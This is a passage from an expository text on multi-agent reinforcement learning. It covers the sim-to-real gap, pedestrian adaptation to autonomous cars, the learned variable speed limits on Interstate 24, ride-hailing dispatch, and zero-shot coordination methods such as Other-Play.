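Replacing actions with "stop" is a simple case of domain randomisation, one of the most widely used ways to narrow the gap. The designer trains the policy in many inaccurate simulators instead of one very accurate one, hoping that a policy that works in all of them will also work in reality. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies properties such as mass and friction. Its example of dynamics randomisation is a policy that OpenAI trained on simulated objects of varying size, mass and friction, then transferred to a physical robotic hand.

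Zhao and colleagues point out that, with several agents, the designer has to randomise the relations between agents as well as each agent's own properties. Suppose each robot has five uncertain properties, and each pair of robots has two more, such as the delay between their steps and the error in their relative position. The designer then has 5 quantities to vary for one robot, 20 + 12 = 32 for four, and 50 + 90 = 140 for ten.

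Too much randomisation makes a policy overcautious, and in the doorway example the range determines whether a robot learns to wait or to go. Suppose a robot without memory trains against partners whose probability of going is drawn uniformly from 0 to 20%. The average is 10%, so going is worth 1 − 11 × 0.1 = −0.1, and the robot learns to always wait. Two robots trained this way never get through. If the range is 0 to 10%, going is worth 0.45 on average, so the robot learns to always go, and two such robots collide at every meeting. Both ranges include the equilibrium value of 9%, but neither produces a policy that works against a copy of itself.

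Randomisation also can't vary what the simulator doesn't contain. A lockstep simulator has no setting for how late a robot finishes, so a designer has to notice the problem and then find a substitute, as the Tencent team did with its "stop" actions.

### Two tests with physical robots

In *IDEA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the timing differences between robots instead of training the robots to handle them. They used two real ground vehicles on four courses: an open floor, a field of obstacles, a maze, and a narrow gate that, much like the doorway, lets one vehicle through at a time. Before each step, one vehicle tells the other that it is ready, and the other, acting as coordinator, signals both to move.

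They treated the physics in a similar way. The policy chooses a movement such as "20 cm ahead", and a feedback controller on the vehicle adjusts the motors until the vehicle has gone about that far. The real vehicles covered 19.4 cm on average, compared with 13.4 cm for vehicles whose policy came from domain randomisation. Each method was tested in ten runs on each course. If collisions and timeouts are the only failures, the new method succeeded in 36 of 40 runs and domain randomisation in 14. Two methods that adapt to the vehicle's recent motion succeeded in 21 and 20.

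With the three older methods, one vehicle finished its task an average of 5.6 to 11.5 steps before the other, or roughly one to two seconds. With the coordinator the difference was zero, which the design nearly guarantees. The new method also had no collisions in 40 runs, but that result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7%. Liu and colleagues did not test the coordinator and the feedback controller separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The coordinator made the tasks take longer, and it works only if every agent is on the same network and waits for the signal. A fleet owner can arrange this for its own vehicles, but not for pedestrians or a competitor's robots.

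The paper includes a bound on the gap. If the same joint action leads to states that differ by at most ε on average between simulator and reality, then

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γLε / (1 − γ)

Here V is the expected return and L measures how sharply V can change with a small change of state. At γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 9Lε. This bound is small on an open floor, where a few centimetres hardly matter. At a doorway, a few centimetres can cause a collision, so L is large and the bound allows a large gap.

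Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this sensitivity with a larger set of trials in *JaxRobotarium*. They trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them more than 200 times on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can use remotely. They compared four learning algorithms on eight tasks, with five real runs for each combination. The robots did about as well as in the simulator on most tasks, and those tasks mainly involve objects that don't react.

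In one of the exceptions, a group of robots chases a faster "prey". A policy trained with the algorithm PQN tagged the prey an average of 4.4 times per run in simulation and 1.4 times on the real robots. For a policy trained with another algorithm, QMIX, the average rose from 0.4 in simulation to 3.6 on the robots. These averages are rough, with standard errors of up to 1.7, but recordings of the runs suggested that a small difference in the robots' positions sometimes made the prey respond completely differently, after which the real and simulated runs diverged further and further. The prey followed a fixed, hand-written rule, which the simulator reproduced exactly. A small physics error was still enough to make the runs diverge, because the prey reacted to it. Jain and colleagues conclude that a simulator can be accurate for single robots and still be inaccurate for several.

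They then trained new policies with random noise added to the actions, and tested these against policies trained without noise.

| Tags per run | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| PQN, no noise | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PQN, with noise | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| QMIX, no noise | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| QMIX, with noise | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The paper describes this as a smaller gap for both algorithms. For PQN, only the relative gap shrank; the absolute difference G grew from 1.4 tags to 2.0. For QMIX, the gap nearly vanished, but the real robots tagged the prey less often than before, a drop within the margin of error. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee good performance, and PQN with noise is the better choice despite its larger gap.

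### Would a good enough simulator close the gap?

All of these faults look fixable. Engineers can measure friction more carefully, stop making simulated agents act in lockstep, and buy more computing power. Realistic simulation is also getting faster. The simulator in *JaxRobotarium* reproduces the output of an older one about 150 times as fast. On this view, the gap is a temporary engineering problem, and a good enough simulator would close it for any number of agents.

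This argument is strong when applied to physics and timing, since modelling a wheel doesn't change its grip. It applies to the behaviour of other agents only if developers can estimate that behaviour from data and it stays the same once the new system is deployed.

Enough data can make the first premise roughly true. Twenty meetings at the doorway were too few to determine a partner's policy, but a company with years of recordings from thousands of cars can estimate quite precisely how people behave around human drivers.

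The second premise is the weak one, and economists know the problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas objected to governments choosing policies with statistical models of how people had behaved under earlier policies. People choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy changes the relationships on which the forecast depends. In the standard example, past data linked higher inflation to lower unemployment, so governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Once a government tries this, firms and workers come to expect inflation and set prices and wages accordingly, and the old relationship no longer holds.

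The same applies to a simulator built from recordings. Let f give the other agents' policies in response to agent i's own, so that π₋ᵢ = f(πᵢ). Recordings made before deployment contain f(π_old), the response to whatever agent i replaced, such as human drivers. After deployment the new agent faces f(π_new). More of these recordings give a more precise estimate of f(π_old), but don't bring it closer to f(π_new). The critique doesn't establish how much behaviour will change, and in some settings the difference may be negligible.

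### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

The difference could be large when pedestrians cross the street. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed crossing as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a car. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians today usually give way even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. Pedestrians who know that a car will always brake can safely step out whenever it has enough room to stop. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, the model suggests that this would slow automated cars down in cities and might hamper their adoption.

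*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) gives a pedestrian a payoff of −1 for waiting for a car and 1 for crossing first. If a crash has a payoff of −1,000, crossing is the better choice only when the car stops with a probability above 99.8%. Suppose human drivers stop 99% of the time. Crossing then has an expected payoff of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so pedestrians wait, and recordings of the street show them waiting. A developer who builds a simulator from these recordings can train a car that always stops, and the car loses no time in simulation because the simulated pedestrians never step out. The recordings accurately show how people behave towards human drivers, but not how they would behave towards this car. On the real street, crossing in front of it has a payoff of 1, so people who have learned that it always stops will step out every time.

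Several virtual-reality experiments give evidence on whether people would learn this. Şahin and colleagues had 36 people deliver pizza on foot in a simulated city, with a small payment for crossing. They jaywalked more often in front of automated cars, mainly because the risk was lower rather than because the cars were automated. In *Over time and under pressure* (2026), 30 pedestrians took part in two sessions. In the second session, they started to cross 31% earlier and looked at the automated vehicle 59% less.

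Data from the first months of a deployment can mislead in the opposite direction. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) found that people waited longer before crossing in front of automated cars, which it attributed to unfamiliarity. In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), people's past crossing habits around human drivers did not significantly predict their behaviour towards automated cars, which depended more on their experience with those cars during the experiment. These studies are small and cover at most a few sessions, with no risk of injury, so they are better evidence that people adapt than of how much they would adapt on a real street.

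Millard-Ball's prediction also depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are automated, and The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that this may be difficult while most cars still have human drivers. Laws and social pressure matter too, since Şahin and colleagues found that traffic rules and their enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of any vehicle. The cars must also stop reliably, which today's don't always do. In *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, Ionescu (2024) reports that a journalist in San Francisco recorded more than a dozen times when Waymo's driverless taxis drove past as he tried to cross.

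### Simulators in which everyone adapts

One reply is to let the simulated pedestrians learn as well. Self-play for driving already does this with the surrounding traffic, and a project on tax policy has applied the idea to Lucas's problem. In its simulated economy, workers learn to earn money while a planner learns to set tax rates. *The AI Economist* (2020) argues that there is little point in training the planner against workers with fixed policies, because the resulting tax policy would ignore how workers respond to it. *The AI Economist* (2021) states that the method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", since the workers adapt along with the policy. The paper also tests the method on a simple one-step economy, where it finds the tax policy that economic theory gives as optimal.

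This answers the critique in its original form, because the simulator no longer treats old behaviour as fixed. But the developer now has to know the function f, whereas a single value of it seemed enough before. This requires knowing what the other agents want and how they learn. In the crossing example, the answer depends heavily on how bad pedestrians consider a crash to be.

| Cost of a crash | Pedestrians cross if the car stops more often than |
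|---|---|
| 100 | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% |

If a car stops 99% of the time, pedestrians learn to step out in front of it in a simulator that uses the lowest cost, and learn to wait in one that uses either of the other costs. Recordings of human traffic can't easily show which cost is right, because if human drivers stop 97% of the time, pedestrians wait under all three. Recordings can help if they cover a time when drivers began to stop more often, for instance after a city started to enforce its crossing laws, but only as far as the new cars resemble those drivers.

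Even correct payoffs don't determine the outcome, because the crossing game, like the doorway, has a separate equilibrium favouring each side. Simulated learners will settle at one or the other depending on their starting points and step sizes. A real city may settle at a different equilibrium from the simulation, because its pedestrians have different habits or the cars arrived more gradually.

According to the 2020 paper, when the workers and the planner learn at the same time, each makes the other's rewards unstable, which is the moving-target problem again. The experiments in the 2021 paper used only four or ten workers.

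The companies that build the cars also adapt, and few simulators would include them. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupted traffic. One pedestrian in San Francisco was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. He correctly guessed that the company had changed the software. The change made his knowledge of the cars out of date, along with any simulator that contained the old cars or pedestrians who were used to them.

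## Learned controllers in the field: motorway speed limits and ride-hailing

Robot taxis share the street with people and machines that their makers don't control. Two other uses of multi-agent learning have avoided much of this difficulty and run at full scale. One sets speed limits on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, using a policy that engineers trained in a simulator and then froze. The other matches drivers with passengers for ride-hailing companies and can keep learning from live data.

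### Sixty-seven controllers on Interstate 24

A variable speed limit is shown on an overhead sign and drops when traffic ahead slows down, so that drivers brake gradually instead of running into the back of a queue. Road authorities have used such signs since the 1960s, nearly always with hand-written rules. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) built 67 sign gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart along 17 miles of Interstate 24. The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day.

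The signs went live on 20 June 2023 under a rule-based algorithm. On 8 March 2024, a team led from Vanderbilt University replaced it with a learned policy. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning for variable speed limits. A notice on the website of the research network CPS-VO, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, reports that after a year the controllers had made 70 million decisions and affected 55 million trips.

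Each gantry is an agent that receives five numbers every 30 seconds. Its own radar sensor provides the traffic speed and the occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor). The next gantry upstream, which drivers pass just before this one, provides its own speed and occupancy readings. The fifth number is the speed limit that the next gantry downstream has chosen. The agent then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

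The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

r = wₐ·r_adaptability + wₛ·r_safety + wₘ·r_mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term encourages limits that step down smoothly towards the back of a queue. The mobility term encourages a high limit when traffic allows it. Without the mobility term, an agent might avoid most penalties by always posting a limit of 30.

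All the agents share one policy network, so the team could train 8 agents and deploy 67. The team trained them on a simulated seven-mile stretch where a busy on-ramp caused a jam in the first hour, which cleared in the second as traffic halved. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each of these drivers also slows the cars behind. The training method, MAPPO, uses a centralised critic and decentralised policies.

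In *MARVEL*, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) next tested the policy in a simulation of the full westbound road with 34 agents. They report that it improved their safety measure by 63.4% over no control, and their mobility measure by 58.6% over the rule-based algorithm from I-24.

### Deciding in a fixed order

The agents choose in order, starting at the downstream end of the road, so each one has its neighbour's choice before making its own. In the doorway example, the same arrangement would mean that robot B decides only after receiving A's decision to go, so the two would not collide.

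The fixed order also makes up for how little of the road each agent observes. If a jam leads one gantry to post 30, the next three upstream can post 40, 50 and 60 in the same round, and drivers meet the first reduced limit a mile and a half before the 30 sign. If all the agents chose at once, each would have only its neighbour's previous choice to go on. The reductions would move upstream one gantry per round and take 90 seconds longer to cover the same distance.

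One central program computes all 67 decisions and sends them to the signs. A neighbour's choice therefore can't reach an agent late or get lost on the way, unlike the reports between agents in the tiger problem. The agents still depend on radar readings, which the system averages over 90 seconds. The program fills in missing readings by interpolation.

### The mask and the guards

To enforce the road authority's rules, the team put an action mask on the policy and added three safety guards, rather than relying on the reward. The mask removes forbidden options before the agent chooses, and the guards correct its choice afterwards.

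| Rule | Situation | What the sign shows |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask: at most 10 mph above the next limit downstream | The next gantry downstream shows 30 | 30 or 40, as the policy prefers |
| Speed matching: close to the actual traffic speed | The policy picks 30, traffic moves at 43 mph and the next gantry shows 50 | 50 |
| Maximum limit: never above the legal limit for that stretch | The policy picks 70 where the maximum is 55 | 55 |
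| Debounce: no single gantry higher than both its neighbours | Drivers would pass 30, then 60, then 50 | 30, then 50, then 50 |

The 10 mph step comes from the federal manual on traffic signs. The speed-matching guard acts when the policy outputs 30, or when it outputs 70 on a crowded road, and usually replaces that limit with the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten. In the debounce example, the middle sign takes the higher of its neighbours' limits. An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used the lower one, which would give 30, 30 and 50.

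These rules restrict what learning can achieve. A policy might find that a limit well below the current traffic speed dissolves a stop-and-go wave, but the speed-matching guard would block that limit. The traffic management centre accepted this loss because it wanted limits it could easily explain to motorists.

The team added the mask and guards only after training the policy. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a cruise controller for the same motorway with its fail-safe switched on (*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The fail-safe brakes as hard as the controller allows whenever a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls to six seconds, and the reward includes a penalty for triggering it. In simulation, the controller cut fuel use in stop-and-go traffic by over 15% when 4% of vehicles used it.

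### A rehearsal on live data

Before a new version of the speed-limit software controls traffic, the team runs it for about a month on live sensor data without showing its decisions on the signs. Engineers monitor the limits it would have posted and correct the algorithm where necessary. The version must then pass a checklist while connected to the traffic centre's software. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process. The learned policy itself ran without controlling the signs from 1 January to 8 March 2024.

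This rehearsal exposes the policy to real sensors and real traffic jams, which matters because the simulator's data differed from the road's. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in 2024 with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of readings must shift to match another. Simulated runs closely resembled each other, real days varied more, and the distance between simulated and real readings was the largest. The update interval was also shorter than in training, at 30 seconds instead of one minute.

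But a rehearsal without control has the same weakness as the recordings of pedestrians, because drivers are still responding to the old limits. This matters little if few drivers obey the signs, so the rehearsal is more informative here than it would be for a car that always stops for pedestrians.

### How often the policy was in charge

According to the papers' abstracts, the learned policy controlled the signs without intervention up to 98% of the time. That figure covers a whole day and excludes the gantries with special limits. Zhang and colleagues report the full results for 34 million decisions between March and September 2024.

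| Decisions without correction by a guard | All gantries | Without special-limit gantries |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The difference between the two columns comes from the assumption that all agents are identical. Training used a maximum of 70 mph everywhere, but TDOT had set lower limits at some gantries, including the six westbound ones closest to Nashville. The policy doesn't receive the local maximum as an input, so it picks 70 there whenever the road is clear, and the guard lowers the limit each time. These six are 18% of the westbound gantries, and the maximum-limit guard corrected 16% of all westbound decisions, so it overrode the policy at those six about nine times out of ten.

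These overrides are harmless because a simple rule gives the right answer. The drop at peak hours is more informative, because the correct limit on a clear road is nearly always the maximum, so quiet nights raise the daily average without testing the policy much. In the eastbound afternoon peak, speed matching alone corrected 11.7% of decisions, even without the special-limit gantries.

Every figure in the table also includes choices made after masking as the policy's own. If an agent would have preferred 70 but the mask left it only 30 and 40, its choice still counts as a decision without intervention. The mask alone is enough to produce stepped limits behind any gantry that posts 30, so the percentages don't show how much of that coordination the agents learned. A low override rate shows that the limits comply with the operator's rules, but not that they are good for traffic.

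### Warnings and response times

The team checked the warnings using data from 276 pole-mounted cameras that track individual vehicles along 4.2 miles of the road. With data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, they simulated drivers passing seven westbound gantries. Whenever a driver would have slowed below 30 mph before the next gantry, the sign should already have shown 30.

| Algorithm and the data it used | Slowdowns with a correct warning | False warnings |
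|---|---|---|
| Old rules, radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy, radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned policy, camera speeds averaged over lanes | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy, camera speeds for each lane | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The improvement over the old rules is 14 percentage points. Only the learned policy with radar controlled the signs, while the other three computed limits for the same traffic without displaying them. Better sensors would have prevented about half of the learned policy's missed warnings, so limits on what the agents can observe cause much of the remaining error.

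The choice of evaluation data mattered almost as much as the choice of algorithm. When the team judged the learned policy by the radar readings it acts on, the policy appeared to warn correctly 98.0% of the time. Radar averages hide short slowdowns from both the agent and the evaluator, so an operator without the cameras would have had no reason to doubt the higher figure.

To measure response delay, the team labelled 546 unexpected jams by hand. On average, the learned policy reacted less than a minute after a jam started, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old rules, a reduction of 75%. The traffic centre's own records of these events, where they existed, came more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff now treat a lowered limit at an unusual time or place as an alarm and point a camera there.

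### What the crash figures can show

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live with the year after, and separated crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit. For the earlier year, they used old radar data to work out when the signs would have shown a reduced limit.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
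|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit shown (or would have been) | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Maximum limit shown | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Sum of the two | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the 14% fall plus the 12% rise. Comparing the two groups is defensible because a sign that shows the maximum can't warn anyone, so the second row gives some idea of what would have happened without the system. Traffic also grew by 6.6%. But the two groups cover different hours and conditions, and the total number of crashes did not fall.

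These figures are even weaker evidence about learning, because the learned policy controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of the "after" year, which began on 20 June 2023. The State of Tennessee (2023) reported that total crashes fell 25%, from 272 to 204, in the first two months, when the old rules still controlled the signs. The total for the full year was almost unchanged, which illustrates how misleading a short before-and-after comparison can be, although the two counts cover different stretches of road and kinds of crash.

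A better-designed evaluation from the University of Tennessee, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), compared I-24 with three other motorway stretches around Nashville to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had without the new signs. There were 1,130 rear-end crashes, the type the signs are most likely to prevent, which is 14% fewer than the estimated 1,314. This is the best evidence that the signs improve safety, but the result reflects the combined effect of both algorithms and the lane-closure signals on the same gantries.

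Their yearly counts of secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, don't show an advantage for the learned policy. There were 97 in the last year before the signs, 78 in the next year, mostly under the old rules, and 96 in the following year, when the learned policy was in use. Chance could explain differences of this size, and traffic was growing. A fair comparison would need to alternate the algorithms on the same road, for example week by week.

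After the signs went live, peak-hour delays rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile westbound and from 1.02 to 1.11 eastbound. Gu and Han attribute the increase partly to heavier traffic and partly to the system's cautious settings.

This disagreement about delay affects the estimated value of the project. Tennessee's final report puts the benefits at 4.98 times the costs, according to the US Department of Transportation's summary in *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). Gu and Han estimate a ratio of 1.13. The state includes savings from shorter delays, while Gu and Han count only prevented crashes, over a shorter period and with a higher discount rate. Their figure may be too high. It includes savings from fewer serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 such crashes, more than the 29 predicted. If 34 is a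 misprint for 24, their calculation is correct. Without these savings, the ratio falls to 0.93.

### The system in 2026

TDOT's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, an undated project page, describes the system as in operation, with ramp signals still at the design stage. It doesn't name the algorithm that sets the speed limits. The summary USDOT posted in July 2026 attributes a 14% reduction in crashes to the AI-based system, but this is the same fall from 18.4 to 15.8 per month, and its data end in December 2024. A second summary, USDOT's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026), concludes that a project should have reliable sensors and data before anyone starts building a model.

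Drivers can adapt to the controllers, which stay the same between releases. Gu and Han found that between September 2023 and April 2024, lane speeds stayed close to the posted limit most of the time in the slow lanes and much less often in the fast lane. These figures don't measure obedience alone, because a driver stuck in a queue also counts as compliant. Gu and Han warn that the signs will lose their effect if commuters learn that nobody enforces the limits. Training the controllers to assume 5% compliance gives some protection against this, and drivers who ignore the legal limit can still find the signs useful as a warning.

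### Ride-hailing: learning that continues in the field

Every few seconds, the dispatch systems at Lyft and the Chinese company DiDi have to decide which free drivers should pick up which waiting riders. The nearest driver is often a poor choice, because each trip determines where that driver will be available next.

The learned part is an estimate V of what a driver can expect to earn from a given place and time onwards. If one leaves out discounting, the score of a possible match is

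fare + V(destination, arrival time) − V(current place, current time)

Suppose V is 20 in the city centre and 12 in a suburb, and changes little during a trip. For a driver in the centre, a fare of 10 to the suburb scores 10 + 12 − 20 = 2. A fare of 8 that ends in the centre scores 8 + 20 − 20 = 8, so the trip with the lower fare ranks higher. With many drivers and riders, an ordinary optimisation algorithm finds the matches that give the highest total score while assigning each driver at most one rider.

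The system then uses completed trips to correct the estimates, with the same kind of update as in Q-learning. If a driver in the suburb gets a fare of 6 back to the centre, the value estimated from that trip is 6 + 20 = 26. With a step size of 0.1, the suburb's value rises from 12 to 12 + 0.1 × (26 − 12) = 13.4, and every later match that ends there scores 1.4 more.

The moving-target problem appears here too, because the suburb's value depends on how many other drivers the company sends there. If too many go, they wait longer and earn less. But their low earnings soon reduce the company's estimate of that value, and the same company decides where everyone goes next. Changing the estimate in small steps helps keep it from swinging back and forth like the doorway robots' policies.

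Xu, Li and colleagues at DiDi described the basic method in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2018). They computed the values from historical trips and reported gains of 0.5% to 5%, depending on the city, in the total value of trips and the share of requests completed. In *Value Function is All You Need* (2021), Tang, Zhang and colleagues added continuous updates from live trips to the method, but the gains they reported came from experiments on recorded data.

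In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023), Azagirre and colleagues estimate that Lyft's version lets drivers serve millions more riders and adds over $30 million in revenue each year. They tested it for weeks in most of Lyft's markets by switching whole markets between the old and new methods. Dividing the riders in a market between the two methods would have biased the result, because both groups would have competed for the same drivers. Company staff took part in all three studies, and the gains are small percentages of a very large business.

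### What these deployments have in common

In each system, a single operator controls all the learned agents. TDOT's controllers change only when the team releases new software, so no agent has to adapt to another that is still learning. Lyft updates its estimates continually, but every match uses the same ones. A central program also makes the decisions in both systems, so agents don't have to infer what information the others have.

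The agents in each system have the same or nearly the same goal. A motorway gantry's controller earns no extra reward by misleading the one at the next gantry. Drivers compete for good fares, but the dispatch system assigns rides according to total fares across all drivers, and no driver has software that learns to outbid the others.

Both systems have few choices, and those choices are easy to check. A gantry has five options, and a dispatch system can only match a free driver with a waiting rider. Hard rules outside the learned part enforce these limits, so even a badly wrong value estimate can't send one driver to two riders. Mistakes are also less serious than those of a robot taxi. A poor match wastes some minutes, and a poor speed limit lasts 30 seconds, during which people still drive the cars.

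Failed deployments are less likely to be published, so a few successes can't prove that any of these features is necessary. But the motorway system shows why having one owner matters. The last controller downstream has no neighbour beyond it, so the program treats the limit past that point as the normal maximum. This works as long as nobody else controls the next stretch. If a second authority installed its own signs there and posted 30 mph just past the boundary, the last Nashville sign could still show 70, and drivers would face a 40 mph drop between two signs even though each system had followed its own 10 mph rule.

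## Partners and opponents not met in training

If a neighbouring authority installed its own learned speed signs just past the Nashville stretch, the two systems would have to work together without having trained together. Researchers study this problem under the names ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. An example is a robot joining an unfamiliar robot football team. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three assumptions: the agents have agreed on nothing beforehand, the designer doesn't control the teammates, and the teammates are cooperative. The competitor's robot at the doorway violates the last assumption because it gains by pushing through.

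In zero-shot coordination, developers build agents for the same task independently, and the agents must coordinate the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) allows the developers to agree on a general learning method, but not on the policies it produces. In ad hoc teamwork, teammates may be of any kind, but an agent usually has time to learn how they behave. A zero-shot agent doesn't have that time, but its developer can assume that its partner was also built to work with unfamiliar agents.

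An unfamiliar partner or opponent changes the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, but not the transition function T, which a slippery floor or a heavier load would change. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of change separately and together in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Two agents moved on a grid with two goals and earned a reward only if both stood on the same goal. Self-play agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Those trained with many goal positions handled new positions well, but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When the positions and the partner were both new, they scored about half as much as an agent whose training had varied both.

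### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without communicating. They receive the lever's value if they pick the same one and nothing otherwise. When all ten levers are worth 1, the players can only guess, so they match one time in ten, for an expected reward of 0.1.

Suppose two agents each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. One lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine give 1. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine because those give more, and chance decides which. Two agents from separate training runs therefore match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would have received 0.9 if both had chosen the odd lever. It is the better choice because it is the only one that both agents can single out, and it would remain better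 at any reward above 1/9.

In training, self-play scores 1.0 and the better strategy scores 0.9, so a developer who compared methods by their training scores would choose self-play, which fails with partners it did not train with.

In the game, the levers have no names or numbers that both players know. People often solve such problems with a focal point, an option that stands out because of their shared background. For example, two friends who have lost each other might both go to a famous landmark. Agents from different developers may lack this shared background.

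### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds the odd lever by using the symmetries of the task. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the transition, reward and observation functions unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise the expected return J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

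E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. Each agent thus learns to work with a partner that may have settled every arbitrary choice differently.

Suppose a policy picks the odd lever with probability d. Its relabelled partner also picks it with probability d and, averaged over relabellings, picks each of the other nine levers with probability (1 − d)/9. The expected reward is 0.9d² + (1 − d)²/9, which is 0.11 at d = 0 and has a maximum of 0.9 at d = 1. In practice, the designer gives each agent its own random relabelling in every training episode, a form of domain randomisation that varies conventions instead of friction or mass.

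If one developer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better by using a different learning method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that the original proof of this was informal and states the problem more precisely.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them during training. The team trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the random seeds and network designs, then paired them with each other. The basic method, SAD, was the leading self-play algorithm for Hanabi at the time.

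| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with other agents trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with their training partners but scored almost nothing with SAD agents they had not trained with. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, an extra training task of predicting whether a card is playable, helped slightly more than Other-Play did on its own.

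The team then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. With the Other-Play bot, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives before the end in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good score with separately trained agents of the same kind can greatly overstate how well an agent will work with people.

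Other-Play removes only conventions that relabelling would disturb. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't change that convention. The designer must also know the symmetries in advance, which is easy for a card game but much harder for a city street.

### Language models at first meeting

Language models share a great deal of background knowledge, which might help them work with partners they did not meet in training. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) raises the question of whether the models have learned ad hoc teamwork as a by-product of their training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models from several developers on nine small coordination tasks and found that they often failed.

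In one task, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses them 5 points but guarantees a total of 5. She can also signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. If Bob shares her convention with probability p and always guesses, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. This exceeds 5 only when p is above 75%.

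Most of the leading models signalled anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that the choice was arbitrary and used "light on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean a dog and treated that as the natural reading. Some models turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

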